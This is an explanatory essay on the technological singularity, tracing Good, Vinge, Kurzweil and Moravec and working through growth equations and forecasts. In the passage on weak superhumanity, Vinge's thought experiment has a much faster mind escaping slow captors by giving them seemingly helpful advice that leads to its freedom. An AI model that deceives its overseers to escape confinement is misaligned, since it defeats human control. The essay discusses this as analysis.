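# The technological singularity as a claim of a sharp break in history

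## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or short period, when technological change becomes so fast, and so driven by minds greater than human ones, that the future breaks with everything before it. Some advocates add that nobody living before the break can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its two best-known versions. Vinge expects the break to come from superintelligence, meaning any mind that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Kurzweil expects it to come from the long acceleration of technology itself. Some critics reply that economies and institutions will spread the change out and keep it gradual. Others accept that change will be very fast but object to it, because they think such speed erodes the memory and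 common background people need to understand one another.

### How the idea arose

*John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary, contains the earliest use of the word that Vinge knew of. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about the accelerating pace of change in technology and in the way people live. Ulam wrote that this acceleration looked like the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value without settling towards any of them. Ulam does not say whether either man meant the term in this technical sense, and his sentence does not mention thinking machines.

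In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to have a better successor, but it includes no estimate of how much better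 or how long each step would take, so it is also consistent with a series of ever smaller improvements.

Vinge began using the word "singularity" in 1983 and set out his case in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He quoted both predecessors and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, but for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

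Kurzweil moved the emphasis back towards progress in general with a 2001 essay on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that each stage of technology speeds up the making of the next, so that progress grows at least exponentially. By 2013 the word "singularity" had spread so widely that Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, could list nine meanings of it in his survey for More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader*. They ranged from accelerating change to its near opposite, the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down.

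### What the metaphor borrows

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at zero. It equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it has no value when x is zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name of Kurzweil's singularity to this kind of breakdown, with the rate of progress as the function. That etymology is reasonable, but it misleads as a description of what Vinge and Kurzweil predict, since neither expects any real quantity to become infinite.

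Physicists use the word similarly, for places where their equations break down. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time grows without limit at the centre of a black hole, and the equations stop giving answers there. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory does not work under those conditions. A singularity is different from an event horizon, which is the surface around a black hole from behind which no signal, not even light, can reach an observer outside. The curvature at the horizon is finite, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it.

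The technological metaphor mixes the singularity with the horizon. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had wanted the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary, which comes from the singularity. He also wanted the blocked view, which comes from the horizon. He did not want the infinity, and he thought that suggesting one was probably the name's greatest weakness. Discussions of the metaphor seldom mention that, in physics, a boundary can be opaque to those outside and quite smooth for those who pass through it.

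### Four kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve, and people often use "exponential" for anything that rises fast. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. The following table starts all four at 1.

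| Decade | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | infinite |

The hyperbolic column stays below even the linear column for thirty years, yet it is the only one that ends in infinity.

Two short equations account for the difference. Write x for the size of the thing that grows, t for time and k for a constant. Suppose first that growth is proportional to size:

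dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. This does not depend on x, so a large quantity takes as long to double as a small one. An exponential curve therefore has no special point, because any two stretches of equal duration have the same shape once rescaled.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of size:

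dx/dt = kx²

The percentage growth rate is now kx, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by the same amount k in every unit of time. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero, and when 1/x reaches zero, x is infinite. If T is the date at which this happens, then 1/x = k(T − t), and so

x = 1/(k(T − t))

In the table, k is 0.02 a year and T is year 50, so the hyperbolic quantity starts out growing at 2% a year.

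A second table shows the same three accelerating curves from the other side, by the year in which each reaches a given size.

| Size reached | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 25 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15.8 | year 37.5 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 20 | year 43.8 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 23.2 | year 46.9 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 34.6 | year 49.95 |
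| 1,048,576 | year 200 | year 43.9 | 25 minutes before year 50 |

Doubling times shrink in both of the last two columns. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. In the double exponential column, the doubling times shrink more slowly and their sum has no upper limit, so the curve is finite on every date, however large it becomes.

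The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Sandberg summarises, gives one mechanism by which population could grow in proportion to its own square. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population rises to whatever level technology can support. Population and technology therefore speed each other up, and the equation for population is dx/dt = kx². Sandberg also gives the general rule that when x grows at a rate proportional to a power of x, an exponent of exactly 1 produces exponential growth, while any exponent above 1 makes x reach infinity at a finite date. Whether a model predicts exponential or infinite growth can therefore depend on a small difference in the exponent, which is hard to measure.

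In Kurzweil's own model, growth always remains finite. He assumes that knowledge and the pace of technology drive each other while the resources for computation grow exponentially, which produces double exponential growth. In a 1999 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, some of whose models did reach infinity, Kurzweil found infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out growth faster than double exponential.

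### Three senses of "discontinuity"

Advocates and critics argue about whether the future holds a discontinuity, or sharp break, but they use the word in at least three senses. Establishing a break in one sense does not establish it in the others.

In the strictest sense, the mathematical one, a singularity is a point where a curve jumps from one value to another or has no finite value. The hyperbola is the only curve above that has one. No real population or economy can follow it to infinity, and the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted curves of this family to population and financial data, treat the infinity as an idealisation that signals a coming change of regime. Several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted world population well, but the actual population has departed from it since 1970. Sandberg concludes that an infinity in a growth model probably marks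 a date near which something outside the model will start to matter. The infinity is therefore a poor reason either to dismiss the model or to believe in infinite progress.

Forecasters usually mean something more modest, a sudden rise above an established trend. If a technology has doubled in quality every ten years for a century and then quadruples in a single year, it has made twenty years' progress in one. An exponential curve can become arbitrarily steep without a break of this kind, because the steepening is part of the trend.

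The remaining sense is that change may come too fast for anyone to follow, which depends on how quickly people can learn as well as on the rate of change. A steady doubling will eventually produce more that is new in a week than a person can learn in a year, without departing from its trend. Conversely, a sudden leap in an obscure branch of engineering may break a trend while hardly anyone outside the field needs to notice.

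### What the hypothesis contains

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen of them did, and Vinge replied, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that the word "singularity" covered three separate claims. He called them Verticality (at some point technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence) and Unpredictability (beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics). If the first two turned out true and the third false, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one that Vinge misdescribed. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not talk past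 each other.

He also thought Unpredictability was a much stronger claim than its supporters realised. It is the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, and anyone convinced of that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

In his reply, Vinge narrowed his position to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He described verticality as only a plausible side effect. Bostrom later set aside the word "singularity", writing in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, that the book was not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the term.

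The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the same material by school. Each of the three schools that Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished has a core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil, has as its core the claim that technology feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies with fair precision.
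- The Event Horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make a future different in kind. In the strong version, knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing at its level. The future is then absolutely unpredictable.
- The Intelligence Explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

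Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting something that would be unpredictable under the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take it over, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The people he classifies do not fit his division neatly. Vinge also accepted Good's runaway, and in his 1998 replies he defended a mild form of unpredictability more confidently than the absolute form.

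Set against these distinctions, the two best-known versions look like this:

| Claim | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Some quantity becomes infinite | No | No |
| Progress leaves its earlier trend | Yes, once superhuman minds drive it | No, the same accelerating curve continues |
| Verticality | Yes, as a likely side effect | Yes, as the direct result of the trend |
| Superintelligence | Yes, as the essence of the claim | Yes, as one product of the trend |
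| Unpredictability | Yes in a mild form, by intuition in a strong one | No for major technologies, which he dates from the curves |
| Expected date | Between 2005 and 2030 | About 2045 |

The two men agree that superhuman minds are coming soon and that change will be very fast. They part over whether it will break with its own past and whether anyone can see beyond it, and their critics dispute the speed or its value. Four questions divide all these positions:

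1. Does research speed itself up once machines do it? Good's loop runs away only if each gain in ability outpaces the growing difficulty of the next improvement.
2. Do economic history, past technologies and recent AI show sharp breaks, or does even dramatic change turn out to follow earlier trends?
3. Can people foresee anything useful about a world run by minds smarter than their own?
4. Does faster change make societies forget, so that people lose the common past they rely on to understand each other?

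## Vinge's claim that smarter minds will break with the past

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, and wrote science fiction for most of his life. The singularity first troubled him as a problem for his fiction. He introduced the term on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982 and put it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In the main passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He adds that this already makes it impossible to write realistic stories about an interstellar future. He says an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear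 war in between to keep the world intelligible.

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people come out of suspended animation fifty million years from now and find the Earth empty. According to the *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a study of singularity fiction, the characters consider and reject several explanations, including alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. The remaining explanation is an extrapolation of past progress. Almost every measure of progress had been growing exponentially, and by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself. A few decades later they could achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still have been goals, but none that the survivors could understand. The novel places all this in the 23rd century, but Vinge himself expected it sooner. *Put government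 in a museum* (Varga, 1987), a review of the book, describes an afterword in which he predicted a change that his readers might live through.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge made the full case at a NASA symposium in March 1993. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes by which science could reach greater-than-human intelligence:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
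- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. But a halt in hardware could hold up all four at once. He thought that every route except the biological one depended on better hardware, and in comments he added to the essay in 2003 he wrote that the biological one did too, indirectly. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) included another route, "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors in everyday objects together amount to a mind. He also guessed in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building it from nothing, because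 people come with the hardest problems already solved, but so far artificial intelligence has advanced faster.

Vinge then drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. A species acquires a thicker coat when the animals with thin ones die in cold winters and the others breed, so each trial takes a generation. People can run the trial in their heads. Someone who imagines the winter can sew a coat before the snow falls, and Vinge wrote that people can solve many problems "thousands of times" faster than natural selection. At a thousand times the speed, a problem that takes natural selection twenty years takes about a week.

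Machines would repeat the gain by running such simulations far faster than brains can. Vinge concluded that this would take people into a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He saw no reason for progress to stop there, because the new minds could create still smarter ones in still less time. The analogy depends on this process, which is Good's loop, because without it faster simulation would be a single jump to a higher speed, after which the pace of progress could become steady again.

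One weakness of the comparison is that a simulation gives right answers only as far as it resembles the world, and somebody has to check it against the world, which can happen only as fast as real events unfold. The philosopher Max More was among those who doubted the change would be as fast as Vinge thought.

Vinge concluded that people must discard their old models once such minds arrive. Most forecasts assume that humans will go on making the important decisions and inventions, which he thought would no longer be true after this point. The strength of his claim varied over the years. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted by Elon University, he said that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable". In a lecture to software engineers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said only that what came afterwards would be "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier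 advances. Critics have attacked the strong version much more than the mild one.

Vinge also answered people who thought something would stop the process. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that brains use physics that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. As Damien Broderick tells it in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge replied that if living neurons do this by natural means, engineers can learn to do it too, perhaps some decades later than planned. The important question would then be "What do you build five months after that!" Vinge thought legal bans were futile too, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids the work merely lets another develop the technology first. His reply to Penrose is a good answer to anyone who objects only to present-day computers, but in making it he gives up his timetable, which is a large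 part of what made his claim striking.

### Why ordinary progress would not be enough

In the symposium paper, Vinge wrote that technical riches without superhuman minds would be "never properly absorbed", citing Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which forecasts the end of progress. Stent had conceded that transhuman intelligence would overturn his forecast.

The reasoning behind the remark is clearer in the notes for a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). There, Vinge quoted "Edelson's law", a half-serious rule that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially. He blamed this on technology progressing too fast for "merely human minds" to keep up.

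Simple arithmetic makes the rule plausible. If an insight comes from combining two findings, then a thousand findings make 499,500 pairs and two thousand make 1,999,000. Doubling what is known therefore roughly quadruples the combinations to try, but the people trying them are no cleverer than before. On this view, more technology adds to the untried combinations, and only better minds can work through them all.

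### Weak and strong superhumanity

One of the two kinds of superhuman mind that Vinge distinguished is the weakly superhuman mind, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He introduced the idea while arguing with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of thinking for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. The captors would have only a few minutes to notice while the prisoner spent years devising helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom.

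Strong superhumanity is a difference in the kind of thinking. To illustrate it, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and he evidently thought it would not. In the symposium version he added that the answer might change if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before being sped up, which implies that strong superhumanity depends on how a mind is organised.

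Weak superhumanity is enough to make progress very fast, but it gives little reason to call the results incomprehensible, because people could follow the work of a fast human-like mind if they had the time. Vinge needs strong superhumanity to claim that people could not follow the work even with enough time. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

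Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit a problem. Ordinary ideas of good and evil assume separate, stable minds joined by narrow channels such as language, so he doubted that they would fit such minds. He thought the future would be this strange even if everything went well, although he hoped that a "knowledge of our roots" would survive.

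Science-fiction writers had already run into the difficulty. Early in Vinge's career, the editor John W. Campbell turned down his proposed story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. By 1993 Vinge was describing an "opaque wall across the future" that more and more writers of technically careful science fiction felt. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most diligent extrapolations now reached it soon, before civilisation had even spread among the planets. Vinge found ways around the problem in his own fiction. Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, singles out the "zones of thought" in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, regions of the galaxy that limit the intelligence of anything inside them.

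As evidence, the wall is limited. A novelist needs characters whose thoughts a reader can share, and a forecaster may need much less.

### The signs he expected first

Vinge predicted that machines would take over "higher- and higher-level jobs". His examples in 1993 were programs for algebra and engineering design, which removed only drudgery. He expected truly productive work to fall to an ever smaller elite, and real technological unemployment to follow. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he borrowed Robin Hanson's picture of a shoreline, in which the dry land is the tasks that only people can do and the water is the tasks that machines can do. The land had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. To the question of whether computers would ever be as smart as humans, he suggested the answer "Yes, but only briefly", meaning that they would soon become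 smarter.

By late 2026 AI systems often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In his 2026 essay *Peri-Singular*, the technologist Mark Pesce writes that programmers were the first to feel machines overtaking them, that copywriters followed in 2025, and that lawyers, health administrators and financial advisers come next. He gives less evidence of unemployment. He mostly describes the grief of programmers who see a machine outdo them, and he also quotes the software engineer Steve Yegge, who noticed early in the year that people working with AI were overworking. Automation of higher-level tasks has plainly arrived, but that alone does not establish the mass joblessness Vinge expected with it.

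The other sign was that ideas would spread ever faster, with even the most radical quickly becoming commonplace. Vinge recalled in the symposium paper that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general culture, whereas by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Fluent conversation with a machine is the recent case that fits best, since it went from science fiction to office routine within a few years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Vinge's own idea of the singularity fits badly. The citations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction run from *Omni* in 1983 through the science-fiction magazines to the *New Yorker* in 2011, where the writer still had to explain the term. A few examples cannot show whether ideas in general spread faster now, so this sign remains unclear.

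Vinge expected other creative people to face the same problem as science fiction writers. He had heard comic-book authors worry about how to create spectacle once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. AI image and video generators have made that a practical worry for many illustrators and film-makers.

### The dates and the speed

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within the next thirty. Vinge still thought the range reasonable in 2003 and kept to it in 2010.

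As of December 2026, the window has four years left. AI systems surpass the best people at some kinds of intellectual work, but none yet does so at nearly all of them. In the abstract of the symposium paper, Vinge made a bolder prediction that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end "shortly after". Whether anybody had the means in 2023 is debatable, but nobody had created superhuman intelligence by then.

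Vinge was also less certain than the dates suggest. In both 2005 and 2007 he called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. That ranks it only among futures without a disaster, so he could have held this view and still thought the singularity less likely than not. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), he said it was "not at all a sure thing".

How long the change itself would take was another open matter. Vinge called a very quick transition a hard takeoff and a slow one a soft takeoff, but his figures moved:

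| Year | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| April 2005 | A few days or hours | Years |
| September 2005 | Perhaps less than 100 hours | Years |

Vinge leaned towards expecting a hard takeoff, which he feared because it would be almost impossible to plan for. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him in 2008 imagining a research group whose experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He pointed to the speed of computer worms and to how much faster early humans changed things than other animals could. Around 1999, he roared that Pesce was a "GRADUALIST!" after Pesce suggested over dinner that the approach to the singularity would take a good while.

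The length of the transition matters for the claim of a sharp break. A transition of a few hundred hours would be a break by anyone's standard. A century-long transition would be slower than the spread of electricity, and the people living through it might see only a long run of new inventions. It could still end in minds that nobody understands, but Vinge's case for a break would then rest on the result rather than the pace.

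### What would count against him

In 1993 Vinge described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, but none would "wake up". They would probably regard the period as a golden age, though progress would end.

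By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was software. Engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still fail to organise it into a mind. He summed this up in a "semi-whimsical" rule: the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If E is the effectiveness of software, H that of hardware and a constant a sets the scale, then

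E = a log₂ H

Each doubling of H adds the same amount, a, to E. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves at a constant rate, and a thousandfold gain in hardware, or about ten doublings, adds only about 10a. Vinge gave no unit for effectiveness, so nobody can test the rule as it stands. The rule would delay superintelligence but not prevent it unless hardware also stalled, because improvement at a constant rate eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one.

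In his 2007 talk, Vinge explained how that could happen. Software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until buyers see no use for faster machines. Manufacturers then slow down, even though no physical barrier stops them, and research on new materials stagnates for lack of better computers. Strong AI and the technologies that depend on it never arrive. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the Singularity was.

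Nearly twenty years later, most of these signs have not appeared:

| Sign of failure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware levels off because people cannot automate its design | Absent. The clock speeds of single processors stalled in the mid-2000s, largely because of heat, but total computing power went on growing |
| Large software projects fail | Present in 2007 and since, without stopping progress in software |
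| Demand for faster hardware falls | Absent. AI developers compete for the fastest chips |
| Writing software remains a job for human engineers | Fading. AI systems now write a large share of new code |
| Huge databases lie idle for want of software to exploit them | Largely absent. Language models learn from enormous collections of text |
| General-purpose nanotechnology assemblers never arrive | Present so far |

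The failures were real when Vinge spoke. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, mentions expensive projects at the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control that had never run. He did not anticipate how little such failures would affect AI.

In 2003, however, Vinge had advised people to watch two trends: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel computers. The second made the difference. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which loosely imitate the connections between brain cells, and their makers train them on examples instead of writing out every rule. Because nobody has to design the finished program piece by piece, this avoids much of the difficulty behind his failure scenario, the Age of Failed Dreams. That is good evidence against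 the failure he feared most, but it bears much less on his larger claim, because a world can escape that scenario and still see its cleverest machines change things at a pace people can follow.

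## Kurzweil's claim that steady acceleration will look like a break

In *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) traces his interest in the future to his work as an inventor. He had noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because they do not work, so he began plotting trends to see what technology would be like by the time he finished a product. This work grew into a theory of all progress, in which the process that leads to the break has been running since life began and superhuman machines are only its next product.

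In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil blames most poor long-range forecasts on the "intuitive linear" view. People expect the next decade to bring about as much change as the last one, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, gives an example. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could read the rest in fifteen years. At a constant pace, it would have taken ten thousand years. But if output doubles every year, the running total passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly ahead of schedule.

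### How the law works

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from feedback, in which people use existing tools to make better ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, then used those computers to design better ones. Kurzweil applies the same idea to biology. Once DNA could record the results of earlier experiments, evolution could build on them, and major changes that had once taken billions of years took tens of millions.

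Feedback alone cannot keep growth going, because every method eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm, and his main example is the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then very fast, then leveling off as engineers exhaust the method's potential.

At that point a new method takes over. As the old one matures, investors put more money into alternatives, and by the time it reaches its limit, one of them is usually already in use in a niche market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already selling well in portable radios. The new method starts its own S-curve from a higher point, and the successive S-curves together form an exponential.

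Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and speed per dollar kept growing through every change of method. The growth also accelerated, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil says it accelerated because people spend more on improving computing as it becomes better value.

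The weakest part of Kurzweil's argument is the assumption that a new method will keep replacing the old one. This has happened four times in computing, which is a good reason to look for a fifth replacement, but nothing in the argument guarantees one. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, then their speed levelled off in the 1960s at a little under the speed of sound. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound but left service without a successor. Kurzweil holds that the law covers all technology, though he claims precise measurements only for information technology.

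He also expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would follow. He was partly right. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in many layers, and the great gains for AI have come from processors that do thousands of calculations at once, which he also foresaw. But processors are still mostly flat, and their makers are still shrinking transistors, though more slowly and at greater expense.

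### The equations

The mathematical part of the essay has three main quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per dollar. W is the world's knowledge of how to build them, and N is the amount that people spend on computing. The constants are c₁ and c₂. Kurzweil begins by assuming that computer power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computer power:

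V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, the equation for exponential growth, with its constant doubling time.

That does not fit his data, in which the doubling time shrinks. He therefore adds spending, which he assumes to grow exponentially at some rate g, and makes the growth of knowledge depend on the total computing power in use:

N = N₀e^(gt)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N₀e^(gt)W

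The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N₀e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The assumption about spending is the only thing that turns exponential growth into double exponential growth. If spending levels off, the model falls back to an ordinary exponential. (The formula printed in the essay contains a slip. It has t² in the exponent, which makes the growth rate rise in a straight line. Kurzweil later gave the correct form.)

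A more serious problem is that the model conflicts with Kurzweil's own figures. Its growth rate for computer power is c₁c₂N, so doubling the spending should double the growth rate. According to *The Six Epochs*, the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to a trillion dollars of revenue a year. Spending therefore rose many thousandfold, and the growth rate should have risen as much. It only tripled, as the doubling time fell from three years to one. Extra spending evidently raises the growth rate much less than the equations assume. This problem doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he takes them from a curve fitted to the data and uses the model only to explain the curve's shape.

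### A small change that leads to infinity

Hans Moravec started from almost the same place and reached a very different result. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the power of computers instead of adding to it. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better chip design doubles the speed, the two together make the computer four times as useful. In suitable units, this means

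V = e^W

As long as people do the research at a steady pace, W grows in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose, however, that computers do the research, so that knowledge grows in proportion to their power. Then dW/dt = V, and the solution is

V = 1/(T − t)

This is the hyperbola, which reaches infinity at the date T.

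Kurzweil acknowledged in the 2001 essay that innovations generally improve computers by a multiple, and he called his own assumption, V = c₁W, conservative for that reason. So the assumption he considered more realistic leads to the infinity he rejects. Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and because searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. But when he weakened the assumption, he found the infinity surprisingly hard to get rid of.

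Moravec (2003) returned to the problem four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He used a single quantity, x, which starts at 1, and varied the rule for its growth. One unit of time is how long x would take to grow about 2.7-fold under ordinary exponential growth.

| dx/dt | What happens to x |
|---|---|
| x | Exponential growth, always finite |
| x(1 + log x) | Double exponential growth, always finite |
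| x^1.01 | Infinite at time 100 |
| x^1.1 | Infinite at time 10 |
| x(1 + log x)² | Infinite at time 1 |
| x² | Infinite at time 1 |

Double exponential growth falls in a narrow range between ordinary exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Squaring the logarithm in the growth equation is enough to produce a curve that reaches infinity. Kurzweil therefore predicts a finite future more because he judges that nothing real can become infinite than because of the equations. He is surely right about that, but it also means that the equations cannot show how growth would slow as it approached physical limits.

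### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most famous figure comes from a simpler calculation. He holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He does not show the working, but the figure comes out if one counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times:

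10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method reproduces two of his other figures. Progress over the whole twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512), or about twenty years at the rate of 2000. The next hundred years' worth of progress, measured at the 2000 rate, takes 25 calendar years: ten at double that rate, ten at four times and five at eight times.

This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the sum becomes an integral:

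∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

A century's worth of progress would then take 30 years instead of 25. The correction lowers the headline figure by more than a quarter, but the twenty-first century would still bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. That conclusion depends on the assumed doubling and on whether anyone can measure "a year of progress".

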